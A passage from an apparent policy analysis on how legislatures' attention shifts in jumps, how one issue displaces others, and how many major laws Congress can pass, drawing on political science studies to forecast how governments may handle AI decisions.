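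Some of the gap between budgets and the other series may come from what each one counts. The statute series records how Congress divides its laws among 19 topics and counts each law once, so a statute that created a licensing system for frontier AI models would count the same as one that adjusted a research grant. The series shows how suddenly Congress turns from one subject to another, but little about how far each law changes policy. Budgets do measure the size of a change, and a small program's budget can double in a year much more easily than a topic's share of all hearings can.

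The earlier American study by Jones and colleagues found similar groupings. Extreme budget changes followed a power law, in which very large changes remain fairly likely, while extreme changes in elections, hearings and laws followed an exponential curve, in which frequency drops off faster as size increases. In the policy series, increases were more punctuated than decreases, which suggests that governments rush into new areas and withdraw from old ones more gradually. An AI program that a government created in a hurry might therefore outlast the problem that prompted it.

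Changes of government do not explain most of the jumps, at least in Britain. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of the Queen's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the coming year. Of the 27 largest shifts in the speech's priorities, only six came in a new government's first year.

Friction also varies over time, and the threshold for action rises when leaders are busy with something else. An AI problem that would get a response in a quiet year might get none during a war.

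### Longer pauses in a polarized Congress

If friction comes largely from the difficulty of reaching agreement, greater hostility between parties should make the pauses longer and the jumps larger. *Measuring the stasis* (Brock and Mallinson, 2024) tested this on American budgets and public laws from 1948 to 2020. It calculated kurtosis for overlapping five-year periods and compared it with the ideological distance between the two parties in the House of Representatives.

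Budget changes became more punctuated over the period, as Brock and Mallinson expected, but the distribution for public laws became less punctuated. They interpret the two results together as a tendency toward fewer laws with higher stakes. According to Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*, the pauses grew longer as polarization jumped in the 1990s and during Barack Obama's presidency, while the bills that passed included large changes to budgets. The House held more than 700 votes in 2023, but fewer than 30 bills became law that year.

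These findings are correlations, and much else about Congress changed over those seven decades. The result for laws also fits poorly with the simple version of the theory, in which more friction should raise kurtosis everywhere. Lewallen's *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* offers a possible explanation. Using public laws from 1949 to 2022, Lewallen found fewer very small changes from one term to the next and more moderate ones, which would lower kurtosis. Changes to Congress in the 1990s made the specialist communities that used to make small adjustments more partisan, and made it easier for majority-party leaders to pass their own agenda.

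For AI, this suggests that Congress may make fewer small corrections and combine more questions in each large bill. The Senate's draft AI safety bill of September 2026 fits that description. Such a bill could settle several problems at once, but a dispute over one part can hold up the others.

### Governments that respond in proportion

Some researchers doubt that policy has to move in jumps. In their "thermostatic" model, officials compare incoming information with a policy's goal and correct any gap, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room gets cold. Small corrections can add up to a large change. In the American Pacific Northwest, officials repeatedly tightened logging rules as evidence of damage grew, and timber harvests from federal land fell by more than 80 percent without a radical overhaul of policy.

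Princen, Siderius and Villasante (2020), in *Information processing in the European Union's Common Fisheries Policy*, found a setting in which they could compare the signal with the response directly. Each year, an international scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, recommends how much of each fish stock boats can safely catch. The EU's fisheries ministers then set the legal limit. For 663 such decisions between 1987 and 2013, the researchers calculated:

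disproportionality = (recommended catch − adopted catch) / average catch limit for that stock

A score of zero means ministers followed the advice exactly, and a negative score means they allowed more fishing than the scientists recommended. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, ministers typically set limits well above the advice. The gap narrowed after 1991, and the average score was close to zero from 2007 onward.

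An average near zero can hide large errors in opposite directions, but the spread of the scores also shrank, and yearly changes in the limits followed yearly changes in the advice more closely. Some individual limits were still far from the advice. For nine of the 11 species, both the recommended and adopted limits fell over time and the adopted limits moved toward the recommended ones, so the scientists do not seem to have closed the gap by giving in to the ministers.

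This result counts against any claim that jumps are unavoidable, since the same institution became more proportionate within about twenty years. Princen and colleagues attribute the change to new thinking about conservation and to adjustments in how the EU makes fisheries policy. They also point out that fisheries have unusual advantages. One respected body supplies advice every year, and both the advice and the decision are numbers in the same units.

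AI policy has nothing comparable yet. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic spans a wide range, and governments have not agreed on what they should do at either end of it. A regular, trusted measurement tied in advance to a specific response would probably bring AI policy closer to the fisheries case, especially for problems that get worse gradually. A newly discovered way to break encryption arrives all at once, so governments would have to make a large policy change even if they measured and responded perfectly.

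### What the shape of change can reveal

Nearly all the evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from the distribution of policy changes, and researchers disagree about how much that can show. Part of the dispute is statistical. Kaplaner and Steinebach, in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2021), point out that kurtosis reflects the tails of a distribution and is almost unaffected by its peak, although political scientists have often used it to measure both. When they removed just the three largest values from a sample of 10,000, its kurtosis changed enormously.

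L-kurtosis is more robust, but it is imprecise in small samples. Kaplaner and Steinebach consider a researcher who calls a distribution punctuated whenever its L-kurtosis is at least 0.05 above the value for a normal distribution. With samples of about 50 drawn from a normal distribution, the researcher would be wrong nearly 15 percent of the time. Kaplaner and Steinebach recommend the Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, which would show how much of the policy change was concentrated in a few years.

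These criticisms do not overturn the main results for budgets, because values of 0.43 to 0.64 are far above any plausible error, but they do weaken finer comparisons. Belgian elections, at 0.14, would not count as punctuated under the 0.05 rule, and a gap such as that between 0.29 and 0.32 could easily be due to chance. Results for the five-year periods in the polarization study also need care, because each period contains far fewer observations than the full record.

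Fat tails can have causes other than friction. Politicians copy one another, and this imitation can cascade into a burst of activity even if nobody had neglected the problem. After a spectacular traffic accident, for example, one member of parliament might question the government about road safety, and members of other parties might follow because they assume their rival has found an important issue. Stock market data hint that such effects matter. Trading faces very little institutional friction, yet the daily changes in the Dow Jones index that Jones and colleagues examined still had fat tails, with a kurtosis of 7.6.

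Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to separate the two causes. They used 10,555 questions that Belgian members of parliament put to the government in the 1990s. To capture friction, they measured how far a party's attention to an issue depended on its own past attention and on how long it had gone without a burst. To capture imitation, they measured how far it followed other parties' earlier attention. They then removed each influence statistically and recalculated the L-kurtosis of what remained:

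| What they removed | Parliament | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| Imitation | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| Friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction accounts for more of the pattern than imitation, particularly in parliament. The method may exaggerate friction's share, because the measure of time since the last burst resets with each new burst and so partly reflects the jumps it is meant to explain. Even with both influences removed, the values remain far above normal. Walgrave and Vliegenthart suggest that human attention may itself be irregular enough to produce some of the remainder.

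This distinction helps predict whether governments will overcorrect on AI. In the friction model, a large response makes up for earlier neglect, but in a cascade, legislators respond to each other, so the response can be much larger than the problem justifies. For example, state legislatures could copy one another's AI bills and pass many laws in quick succession without any new evidence of harm.

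### When problems share a cause

For AI, the argument's most important weakness is its assumption that the problems governments face do not change in jumps. Researchers need to know this to infer that jumps in policy come from inside government. Nobody can measure the severity of every social problem, so Baumgartner and colleagues rely on the central limit theorem again. Governments face thousands of problems, most of them unrelated. In any year some get worse and others get better, so the changes often cancel out. They write that "no single one of them overwhelms the entire government at any one time", so the combined changes should be normally distributed.

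Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, shows that this inference also requires the spread of changes to stay constant over time. That spread is not constant for a major opinion survey question, which might serve as one input to policy.

Suppose that problems change with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten, and 4 in the tenth. Even if a government responded to every change in exact proportion, its policy changes would still have a kurtosis of about 13. A researcher who assumed that changes in the problems were normally distributed would wrongly attribute this result to friction, when it came from the problems themselves.

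AI also threatens the assumption that problems are mostly unrelated, since one model release can worsen several of them together. If n problems have the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

When 100 problems are unrelated, most of their changes cancel, so the standard deviation of the average change is only a tenth of that for a single problem. If the changes have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, it is more than half, and adding more problems barely reduces it.

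Baumgartner and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that all the institutions in a country face the same problems, so differences between them must come from the institutions themselves. Apart from the issue of units, this defends the finding that budgets are more punctuated than bills, but not forecasts that use past records to estimate how large future jumps will be. Most of the American policy series begin in the 1940s. If AI makes problems more correlated than they have been since then, those records will understate the risk of several large corrections being needed at once.

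The friction simulation also puts no limit on how many problems a government can act on at once. It follows one stream of signals, and once pressure passes the threshold, the government responds in full, however large the response. Suppose that ten AI problems each followed the four signals in the worked example during the same four periods. The government's total response would be 1.8 in the first period, 3.0 in the second, 3.8 in the third and 21.3 in the fourth. The simulation would let the government make all ten corrections together, but a real legislature would have to choose among them, and the pressure from the problems it left out would keep building.

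## What gets pushed aside when one issue takes over

A legislature that has to choose among urgent problems will leave some out, often without anyone deciding that they matter less. Political scientists call it issue displacement when one problem loses attention because another has taken its place.

Suppose that leaders can work on five problems at once and choose the five with the most pressure to act. If seven problems have pressures of 10, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the threshold for attention is 5. Then a war and a banking crisis begin, with pressures of 12 and 11. The top five are now 12, 11, 10, 9 and 7, so the threshold rises to 7. The problems at 6 and 5 drop off the agenda, although they are as serious as before. The threshold was fixed in the friction simulation, but here it depends on what else is happening.

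Attention to one problem can also make lawmakers more likely to take up a related one, which researchers call spillover. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, for example, Congress debated mental health as well as gun control. *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium* (DeGolia, 2014) explains such cases partly by the effort of learning a subject. A legislator who knows enough to write a law on air pollution probably knows much of what a law on water pollution requires.

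### Core functions of government

Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) argue in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas* that governments always put defense, international affairs, the economy, the running of government, and law and order ahead of other issues. They call the remaining issues "selective" because a government can choose whether to deal with them.

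They tested this on about 50,000 policy statements from annual speeches in Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the speech is the State of the Union address. Most of the series begin in the 1940s or 1950s. They calculated each speech's entropy across 19 topics, on a scale from 0 to 2.94. They then estimated how entropy changed with each topic's share of the speech, controlling for the previous year's entropy, the length of the speech, the party in power and differences between countries.

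Each extra percentage point of attention to international affairs was associated with a fall of about 0.010 in entropy. For the economy, defense and government operations, the fall was 0.005 to 0.006. Entropy rose with attention to most other topics, and the largest increase, 0.039 per point, was for space, science, technology and communications. Law and order did not fit the pattern for core functions. Jennings and colleagues conclude that core issues displace selective ones but not each other, and that leaders turn to selective issues when core issues are less pressing.

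Part of this pattern follows from the entropy formula. If one topic grows and all the others shrink in proportion, entropy falls only when the growing topic's share is already above e^−H, where H is the current entropy. At the six-country average of 2.2, that cutoff is 11 percent. A topic with a 1 percent share growing this way would raise entropy by about 0.024 per percentage point, which is more than half of the estimate for technology. The study is therefore better evidence that large topics narrow the agenda than of which small topics lose attention. Without the American speeches, the result for defense changes sign and is no longer statistically significant.

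Barack Obama's presidency began with a core issue that had arrived without warning. The Democrats' platform of August 2008 promised major reforms of health care, climate policy and immigration. Three weeks later, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. As the political scientist Fagan recounts, stabilizing the economy took up much of the new government's time, and the Democrats chose to pursue health care ahead of a carbon-trading system and a path to citizenship. They lost the House in 2010, which ended any near-term chance of passing the other two.

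### The pandemic in Germany

Knill and Steinebach (2022), in *What has happened and what has not happened due to the coronavirus disease pandemic*, studied which topics lost attention in the German parliament during COVID-19. They chose Germany as a hard test of whether one issue displaces others, because its strong bureaucracy and committees should help it handle many issues at once. For each topic, they compared its share of the bills and other policy proposals that reached parliament from January 2020 to February 2021 with its average share from 2016 to 2019.

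| Topics that gained most | Change in share | Topics that lost most | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic commerce | +252% | Immigration | −70% |
| Agriculture | +41% | International affairs | −29% |
| Education | +38% | Civil rights | −27% |
| Government operations | +32% | Technology | −26% |
| Social welfare | +24% | Environment | −24% |

Proposers cited the pandemic to justify 85 of the 375 proposals, and topics with more of these proposals tended to gain share. This is partly automatic, because the same proposals count toward the gains. Health did not gain share, because the government took most of its health measures by executive order.

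The disruption was also narrower than it looks in the table. Shares vary in ordinary years, and only five of the 20 topics changed more than usual. Immigration and domestic commerce clearly did. A fall of 26 percent for a small topic such as technology could be normal variation.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, parliaments in Andorra, Estonia, France and elsewhere restricted their agendas to urgent or COVID-related business, according to an openDemocracy report that drew on updates from the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The French Senate cut its full meetings to one a week, with ten questions.

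### What Brexit delayed

Britain's withdrawal from the European Union displaced domestic policy for years, though mostly not by using up Parliament's time. Atkins, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *Barriers to delivering new domestic policies*, counted 2,640 hours of sittings in the House of Commons chamber between the 2017 election and July 2019. Brexit took 485 of them, or 18 percent. Members spent another 135 hours on Brexit bills in committee.

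Parliament still passed 51 government bills, or one every seven sitting days, compared with nearly one every six in the previous seven years. Their content changed more than their number. Six concerned Brexit, eight were routine money bills and nine dealt with Northern Ireland, which had no working executive. Most of the other 28 were narrow. In mid-2019, the government was filling time in Parliament with low-priority business, including more than eight hours of debate on a ban on wild animals in circuses, which affected 19 animals.

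Ministers and officials were harder to spare. About 16,000 civil servants were working on Brexit by February 2019. They included about 400 of the Treasury's 1,300 staff, although the department had recruited only 260 extra people since the referendum. The Institute for Government, the think tank where Atkins and colleagues worked, reported separately that departments were moving 4,000 civil servants off their normal jobs to prepare for leaving without a deal.

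Small measures were delayed as well as large ones. A draft law to protect hospital and prison pharmacists who made dispensing errors had to wait because government lawyers were busy with Brexit. Consultation on a long-promised domestic abuse bill ended in May 2018, but the bill was slow to reach Parliament and seemed to be a lower priority than Brexit, according to the New Statesman. The government announced a policy paper on adult social care in March 2017, then repeatedly delayed it. In *Domestic policy delays are a Brexit issue*, Andrews attributes that delay as much to limited political capacity as to a shortage of officials.

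Brexit is an imperfect measure of how much one issue displaces others, because Prime Minister Theresa May also lost her majority in the 2017 election. Some bills stalled because the government expected to lose the vote, and a prison reform bill fell when she called that election. Brexit also made agreement harder on other subjects. Members of Parliament amended a finance bill and a bill on Northern Ireland to influence how Britain left the EU. An issue that dominates politics can slow even the unrelated bills that legislators do take up, because its supporters and opponents try to use those bills to influence it.

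### When the news is busy

When a government neglects a problem, it is hard to tell whether another problem distracted it or the neglected one was less serious. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) separated these explanations in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. They studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 to test whether victims were less likely to receive American relief if the disaster happened to coincide with other big news.

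A storm in India killed about 250 people when there was little other breaking news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US government relief. About a year later, a similar storm in India killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover that storm, and its victims received no US government relief.

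Eisensee and Strömberg measured how busy the news was by how many minutes evening newscasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. When those stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. Overall, the networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and about 20 percent received relief. During the Olympic Games, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. The timing of the Olympics is unrelated to how badly an earthquake damages a city, so differences in need probably don't explain these drops.

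The effect of the Olympics was just as strong when the researchers left out the politically contentious Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the effect of busy news persisted when they left out the busiest third of each year. Both results count against the possibility that officials were distracted themselves, rather than responding to what was on television.

News coverage affected relief most in borderline cases. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because catastrophes get help and minor floods don't, whether or not they are covered. Coverage also depended on the kind of disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance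 of being covered. By analogy, a sudden AI-enabled cyberattack would probably get attention more easily than a slow loss of entry-level jobs, even if the job losses did more harm.

Governments can also take advantage of distraction. Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, studied 1,647 executive orders that American presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. When the next day's top three stories were five minutes longer, the chance that a president signed an order rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 10 percent. This happened only when the opposing party controlled Congress and could be expected to object. The timing matched foreseeable news, such as sports and campaign events, but not surprises such as earthquakes and mass shootings.

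Governments can therefore still act on issues that get little attention. Djourelova and Durante cite research that found representatives in Congress were more likely to vote with special interests, and against their constituents' preferences, when non-political events dominated the news. If the same holds for AI, agencies, presidents or small groups of legislators will settle some displaced questions with less scrutiny, and companies will have more influence over the result.

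### Related issues that rise together

DeGolia looked for spillover and crowding out in the US Congress by comparing each topic's yearly share of hearings with other topics' shares of new laws. In years when energy made up a larger share of hearings, the environment tended to make up a larger share of new laws (a correlation of 0.49). Hearings on the environment had almost no correlation with energy laws (0.02). The shares of laws on energy and the environment tended to rise together, but only weakly (0.31).

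When defense and international relations made up a larger share of laws, the environment tended to make up a smaller share (a correlation of −0.58). The correlation between defense and science and technology laws was only −0.19 and could easily be due to chance. Past lawmaking therefore offers little direct support for the idea that defense crowds out technology, although the speeches Jennings and colleagues studied suggest that it does.

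These are simple correlations, as DeGolia acknowledges. Two topics can move in opposite directions over several decades for unrelated reasons, and because shares must add up to 100 percent, a gain for one topic always means a loss elsewhere. DeGolia also found tentative signs that topics cluster more when they belong to a committee with a broad remit. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which also handles health and environmental matters, has one of the broadest remits, while the Armed Services Committee has one of the narrowest.

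### Does attention come back?

Displacement would matter less if governments later made up for it. Fagan found some evidence that they do, by comparing the parties' election platforms with roll-call votes in Congress. In the first two years after a presidential election, Congress votes more often on issues that the winning party's platform emphasized. After the midterm elections, it turns away from those issues and back to the other party's priorities, even if that party is in the minority. Fagan thinks this happens because problems build up in neglected areas until Congress has to address them.

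Knill and Steinebach found no such general recovery in Germany. They examined four economic crises, in 1982, 1994, the early 2000s and 2008–09. For each of 20 topics, they compared the share of attention it lost or gained during the crisis with its share over the following four years. Across the 80 comparisons, topics that had lost attention did no better afterward than topics that had gained it. Housing and education lost share in all four crises.

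A flat line means that neglected topics did not receive extra attention to make up for what they had missed, though they may still have returned to the agenda. If a topic normally gets ten proposals a year and gets five during a crisis year, it may well return to ten, but it does not rise above ten to make up for the missing five.

Three topics did rebound strongly, each helped by outside events. Dying forests brought the environment back in the 1980s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the new European single market created work on foreign trade in the 1990s, and the Fukushima nuclear accident revived energy policy in the early 2010s.

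The two findings may be compatible, because Fagan studied shifts over the American electoral cycle, in which an opposition party keeps pressing for its own priorities. A technical AI problem that neither party emphasizes would have no such advocate, and might get attention only after a crisis of its own, as German environmental policy did.

Even if attention reliably returned to a neglected issue, it would help little with a decision that can come too late. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a developer offers a dangerous model for download. The chance that a legal limit would still come in time is 0.95ᵗ after t months, or 54 percent after one year and 29 percent after two. Waiting for the next Congress would therefore lose most of the limit's value. If only a crisis restores attention, that crisis may be the harm the limit was supposed to prevent. By contrast, a later Congress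 can still pass the same rules on how chatbots treat children, although the delay harms children in the meantime.

### AI issues as rivals and companions

The Comparative Agendas Project's file of congressional hearings ends in 2021, so it cannot show what AI displaced in 2026. The entries below are inferences about the six decisions described earlier, with some support from the older evidence.

| AI decision | Might gain attention alongside | Might lose attention to |
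|---|---|---|
| Replacing weak cryptography | Other national security business | An emergency that needs the same security officials |
| Limiting frontier models | Hearings on cryptographic flaws or cyberattacks | A war, a recession or a more popular AI bill |
| Stopping chip smuggling | Disputes with China over security or trade | A domestic economic crisis |
| Protecting children from chatbots | Other bills on children's safety online | A war or a recession |
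| Paying for data-center power | Energy prices and the cost of living | A security crisis that leaves energy prices alone |
| Regulating autonomous weapons | Wars in which armies use such weapons | Conflicts that make governments less willing to negotiate |

Whether a decision gets pushed aside depends mainly on whether leaders see it as part of a core function of government. If they treat AI as a branch of technology policy, it will probably get less attention whenever a war or recession begins. Treating it as national security would give it a stronger claim to attention, but might also favor the parts of the problem that defense officials handle. Leaders could see limits on frontier models as either technology policy or national security.

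Events in September 2026 loosely fit this pattern. The measure on consumers' electricity costs had better prospects than the Senate's AI safety bill, and it concerned the economy, which is a core issue. But the electricity measure was also weak, and senators disagreed about the safety bill, so displacement may have had little to do with the difference.

Public interest will also affect the order, though some groups' interest counts more than others'. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, sorted the tweets of members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 into 100 topics and compared their timing with tweets by different groups of citizens. Legislators were more likely to follow the public's attention than to lead it, and they followed their own party's supporters much more than the general public. The comparison of timing can't show what caused legislators' attention to shift. If legislators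 still behave this way, an AI issue that excites one party's supporters will probably overtake one that slightly worries most people.

Lawmakers are most likely to make AI decisions together when those decisions require the same knowledge or go through the same committee. A senator who has learned how companies used unreleased models to find cryptographic flaws has also learned something about testing those models before release. The child-safety package that passed the House in June combined rules on chatbots with other protections for children. Hearings on data-center power could also make environmental laws more likely, if they work like earlier hearings on energy.

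Outside AI, the issues most at risk are probably those that lost attention in earlier emergencies. An AI-driven recession could push aside housing and education, as Germany's economic crises did, while a security emergency might do the same to environmental policy. If Energy and Commerce took on much more AI work, its members and staff would have less time for health and environmental bills. Laws unrelated to AI could also be delayed, because government lawyers drafting emergency rules for AI models cannot draft a law on pharmacists' mistakes at the same time.

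## How many major laws a legislature can pass

How many issues a legislature sets aside depends partly on how many laws it can pass. From 1947 to 1990, the US Congress passed an average of about six important laws a year across all subjects. Legislatures have worked many times faster in emergencies, usually by skipping stages where someone might have caught mistakes.

### Where a bill waits

In the US Congress, lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn a member's idea into legal text. The member then introduces the bill, and it goes to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills stop here because the committee's chair never schedules them. Committees work in parallel, so Congress could examine more bills if the chairs wanted it to.

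The majority party's leaders choose what gets a vote on the House floor. They can pass an uncontroversial bill after 40 minutes of debate if two-thirds of the members voting agree. The Senate can be even quicker when nobody objects. If a single senator objects, the Senate's leaders generally need 60 votes to end debate. Even when they have the votes, they must wait a day between asking for the vote and holding it, and senators can then debate for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force this twice, once over whether to take up the bill and once over the bill itself, so one bill can occupy the Senate for a week and a half. If the Senate meets in about 35 weeks a year, it could get through roughly 23 such bills if it did nothing else, but it spends much of that time confirming judges and officials.

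Both chambers then have to pass identical text, and the president has to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

Legislators often avoid the wait for floor time by attaching a proposal to a bill that is almost certain to pass. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, April 2025 testimony by the head of the House drafting office, gives the example of the annual defense bill for 2025. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments and adopted 338, and the bill grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484. An AI measure can become law this way if the managers of the larger bill accept it. Congress can also use a special budget procedure to pass taxes and spending with a simple majority in the Senate, but that procedure excludes most regulation.

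### The lawyers who write the bills

The House drafting office prepares far more legislation than Congress passes. In the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, it prepared 30,494 bills, although members introduced only 10,564. It also prepared 21,484 amendments. For its 68 attorneys, that averages about 380 bills and amendments each per year, or three every two working days.

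Burke's figures show how the office has grown:

| Congress | House bills introduced | Attorneys | Bills per attorney | Average experience (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 157 | 15.5 |
| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 171 | 12.8 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 165 | 12.3 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 155 | 11.4 |

The office's hiring kept pace with the number of bills, which rose by 43 percent over these four Congresses, but its attorneys' combined years of experience rose by only about 6 percent. By early 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58 percent of whom had served for less than ten years, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

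New attorneys also slow the office down at first. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts who draft laws on a subject must also teach newcomers to do it. The office partly avoided this in 2025 by rehiring four former attorneys, who needed no training and could teach the others.

The workload is growing more slowly than some reports imply. Requests for bills rose by only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months of the current Congress compared with the same period two years earlier, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to Burke's March 2026 testimony, reported by The Next Web. In the first 60 days, they rose by 72 percent, from 3,271 to 5,623, and BPC Action (2026), an advocacy group, told appropriators in a March letter that requests had "skyrocketed". These figures imply that requests after the first 60 days were about 6 percent lower than in the same period two years earlier,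 so most of the surge seems to have come from members asking earlier. Individual requests may still be taking longer, partly because the office has to repair bills that staffers drafted with AI.

A shortage of drafters probably does little to limit the number of major laws. The 118th Congress passed 274 laws in total, and the House drafting office alone prepared 111 bills for every law passed. The shortage matters more for the quality of laws, particularly when Congress is in a hurry. In the tax law of December 2017, which passed about seven weeks after its introduction, Congress accidentally left shop and restaurant renovations out of a tax break meant to cover them. It corrected the mistake more than two years later.

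Members of the House tax committee once decided what a bill should do before anyone drafted it, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*. A veteran drafter would then question their staff about the consequences and write the text. In the mid-1990s, the committee began requiring full legal text before it met to amend a bill. Drafters now start earlier and often have to rewrite text as the policy changes.

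### Twelve important laws every two years

The number of laws Congress passes is a poor measure of how many major decisions it makes. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) cites Brookings Institution data showing that Congress passed about 828 bills per two-year term in the 1950s, roughly three times as many as in 2023–24. But many laws only name a post office, and important laws tend to be much larger today. According to The Conversation, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and the American Rescue Plan of 2021 count as just two laws, but earlier Congresses would have divided them into dozens.

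David Mayhew, an American political scientist, counted only important laws. For *Divided We Govern* (1991), Mayhew used journalists' end-of-session reports to find laws that seemed important at the time, then used histories by policy specialists to add laws whose importance became clear later. The result was 267 laws in the 22 Congresses from 1947 to 1990, or 12 per Congress. They were unevenly spread:

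| Period | Congresses | Important laws | Average per Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–60 | 7 | 59 | 8.4 |
| 1961–76 | 8 | 140 | 17.5 |
| 1977–90 | 7 | 68 | 9.7 |

The lowest total was five, in 1959–60, and the highest was 22, in each of 1965–66, 1969–70 and 1973–74. The last two of those Congresses had Democratic majorities and Republican presidents. Mayhew found that divided control made little difference overall. Congress passed an average of 11.7 major laws under divided control and 12.8 when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Mayhew has since published similar lists for later Congresses, including *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*.

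These counts leave out the problems that Congress failed to address. To estimate those failures, the political scientist Sarah Binder used newspaper editorials to identify the most prominent issues facing each Congress, then checked which ones it acted on. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she found that Congress had at times deadlocked on about three-quarters of these issues. A Congress that passes 12 important laws may therefore leave many more issues unaddressed.

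If each of the four pending AI decisions that involve Congress needed its own major law, they would make up two-thirds of the major laws Congress passes in an average year.

### Work that comes back every year

Congress cannot spend all of its capacity on new problems. In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), the political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue that much of its agenda is effectively compulsory, because budgets run out each year and many programs have expiration dates. Lawmakers often set these dates so that a later Congress will have to review the programs.

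Congress traditionally has a dozen spending bills a year, according to an expert quoted by PolitiFact. That makes 24 per Congress, twice Mayhew's average for important laws. If each bill took three days on the Senate floor, a year's dozen would use 36 of the roughly 170 days the Senate meets each year. Congress now usually merges them into one or a few enormous bills, which saves floor time but leaves members little chance to examine the contents. Even bills normally considered must-pass stalled in 2023, according to Good Authority's *Why Congress's 2023 was so dismal* (2023).

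Congress has also fallen far behind on renewing programs. In 2024, the Congressional Budget Office found that more than 1,200 authorizations, the laws that set up programs and permit spending on them, had lapsed. Congress was still giving over $500 billion a year to activities whose authorizations had lapsed. Most of those programs continue anyway, so the backlog does less immediate harm than it might seem to, but it means that Congress regularly misses the reviews it scheduled for itself.

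Temporary AI laws would add to this compulsory work. Because AI is changing quickly, an expiration date is an obvious way to avoid being stuck with an outdated rule. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, for example, would suspend state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed ten temporary laws in one term, it would have to reconsider all ten a few years later, along with any new problems.

### Fifteen laws in a hundred days

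Legislatures can temporarily pass major laws much faster. When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and most states had closed their banks or restricted withdrawals. In a special session from March 9 to mid-June, known as the Hundred Days, Congress passed 15 major laws.

Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on the first day of its 1933 special session. Most House members had no copy of the bill, so a clerk read it aloud. The House debated it for about 40 minutes and approved it without a recorded vote. Roosevelt signed it that evening.

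Other measures were less rushed than they looked. Officials from the previous administration had helped prepare the banking bill. Congress had approved earlier versions of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and flood-control agency, in 1928 and 1931, but presidents had vetoed them. The new Congress could quickly pass proposals that had been waiting for years because it had large Democratic majorities and a president who would sign them.

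Congress and the Supreme Court later undid major parts of the Hundred Days legislation. In 1934, Congress restored some of the veterans' benefits it had cut, overriding Roosevelt's veto. In 1935, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the industrial codes at the center of the National Industrial Recovery Act, partly because Congress had given the president too much lawmaking power. The Court struck down the main farm program the following year, and Congress passed a replacement in 1938. Other laws lasted much longer, including the one that created federal insurance for bank deposits.

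### Poland's two weeks

Poland's first government led by non-communists since the 1940s took office in September 1989, while prices were rising extremely fast. Finance minister Leszek Balcerowicz sent parliament a package of about ten laws on December 17. A special committee examined the package as a whole, and both chambers passed it. The president signed the laws on December 31, and they took effect the next day.

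The laws covered banking, credit, taxes, foreign currency, customs, state-owned companies and unemployment. These laws, along with decisions to free most prices and make the currency convertible, replaced much of the planned economy. Monthly inflation fell from nearly 80 percent in January to under 5 percent in March. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent by the end of 1991. Parliament had offered unemployment benefits even to people who had never worked, but tightened the rules within two years as costs rose.

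The German sociologist Claus Offe doubted that countries in Poland's position could manage so much at once. In *Capitalism by Democratic Design?* (1991), he described a "triple transition" in which Eastern European countries had to settle their borders and national identity, write democratic constitutions and create market economies at the same time. Western European countries had mostly done these things one after another over centuries.

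Offe focuses more on how the decisions interfere with each other than on how many there are. Market reform needs a government that people accept as legitimate, which requires democracy. But reform hurts many people before it helps them, and democracy lets those people vote to stop it. A dispute over who belongs to the nation can undermine both market reform and democracy.

Poland's success counts against the most pessimistic reading of Offe, but Poland also faced an easier problem because its borders and national identity were largely settled. It also put off adopting a full new constitution until 1997. Poland therefore passed many laws at once on only one of the three transitions, and took the others more slowly.

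Some AI decisions could interfere with each other in the way Offe described. For example, governments might need the wealth from AI to compensate people who lose their jobs, but those people could elect legislators who block the technology before it produces that wealth.

### The pandemic spring

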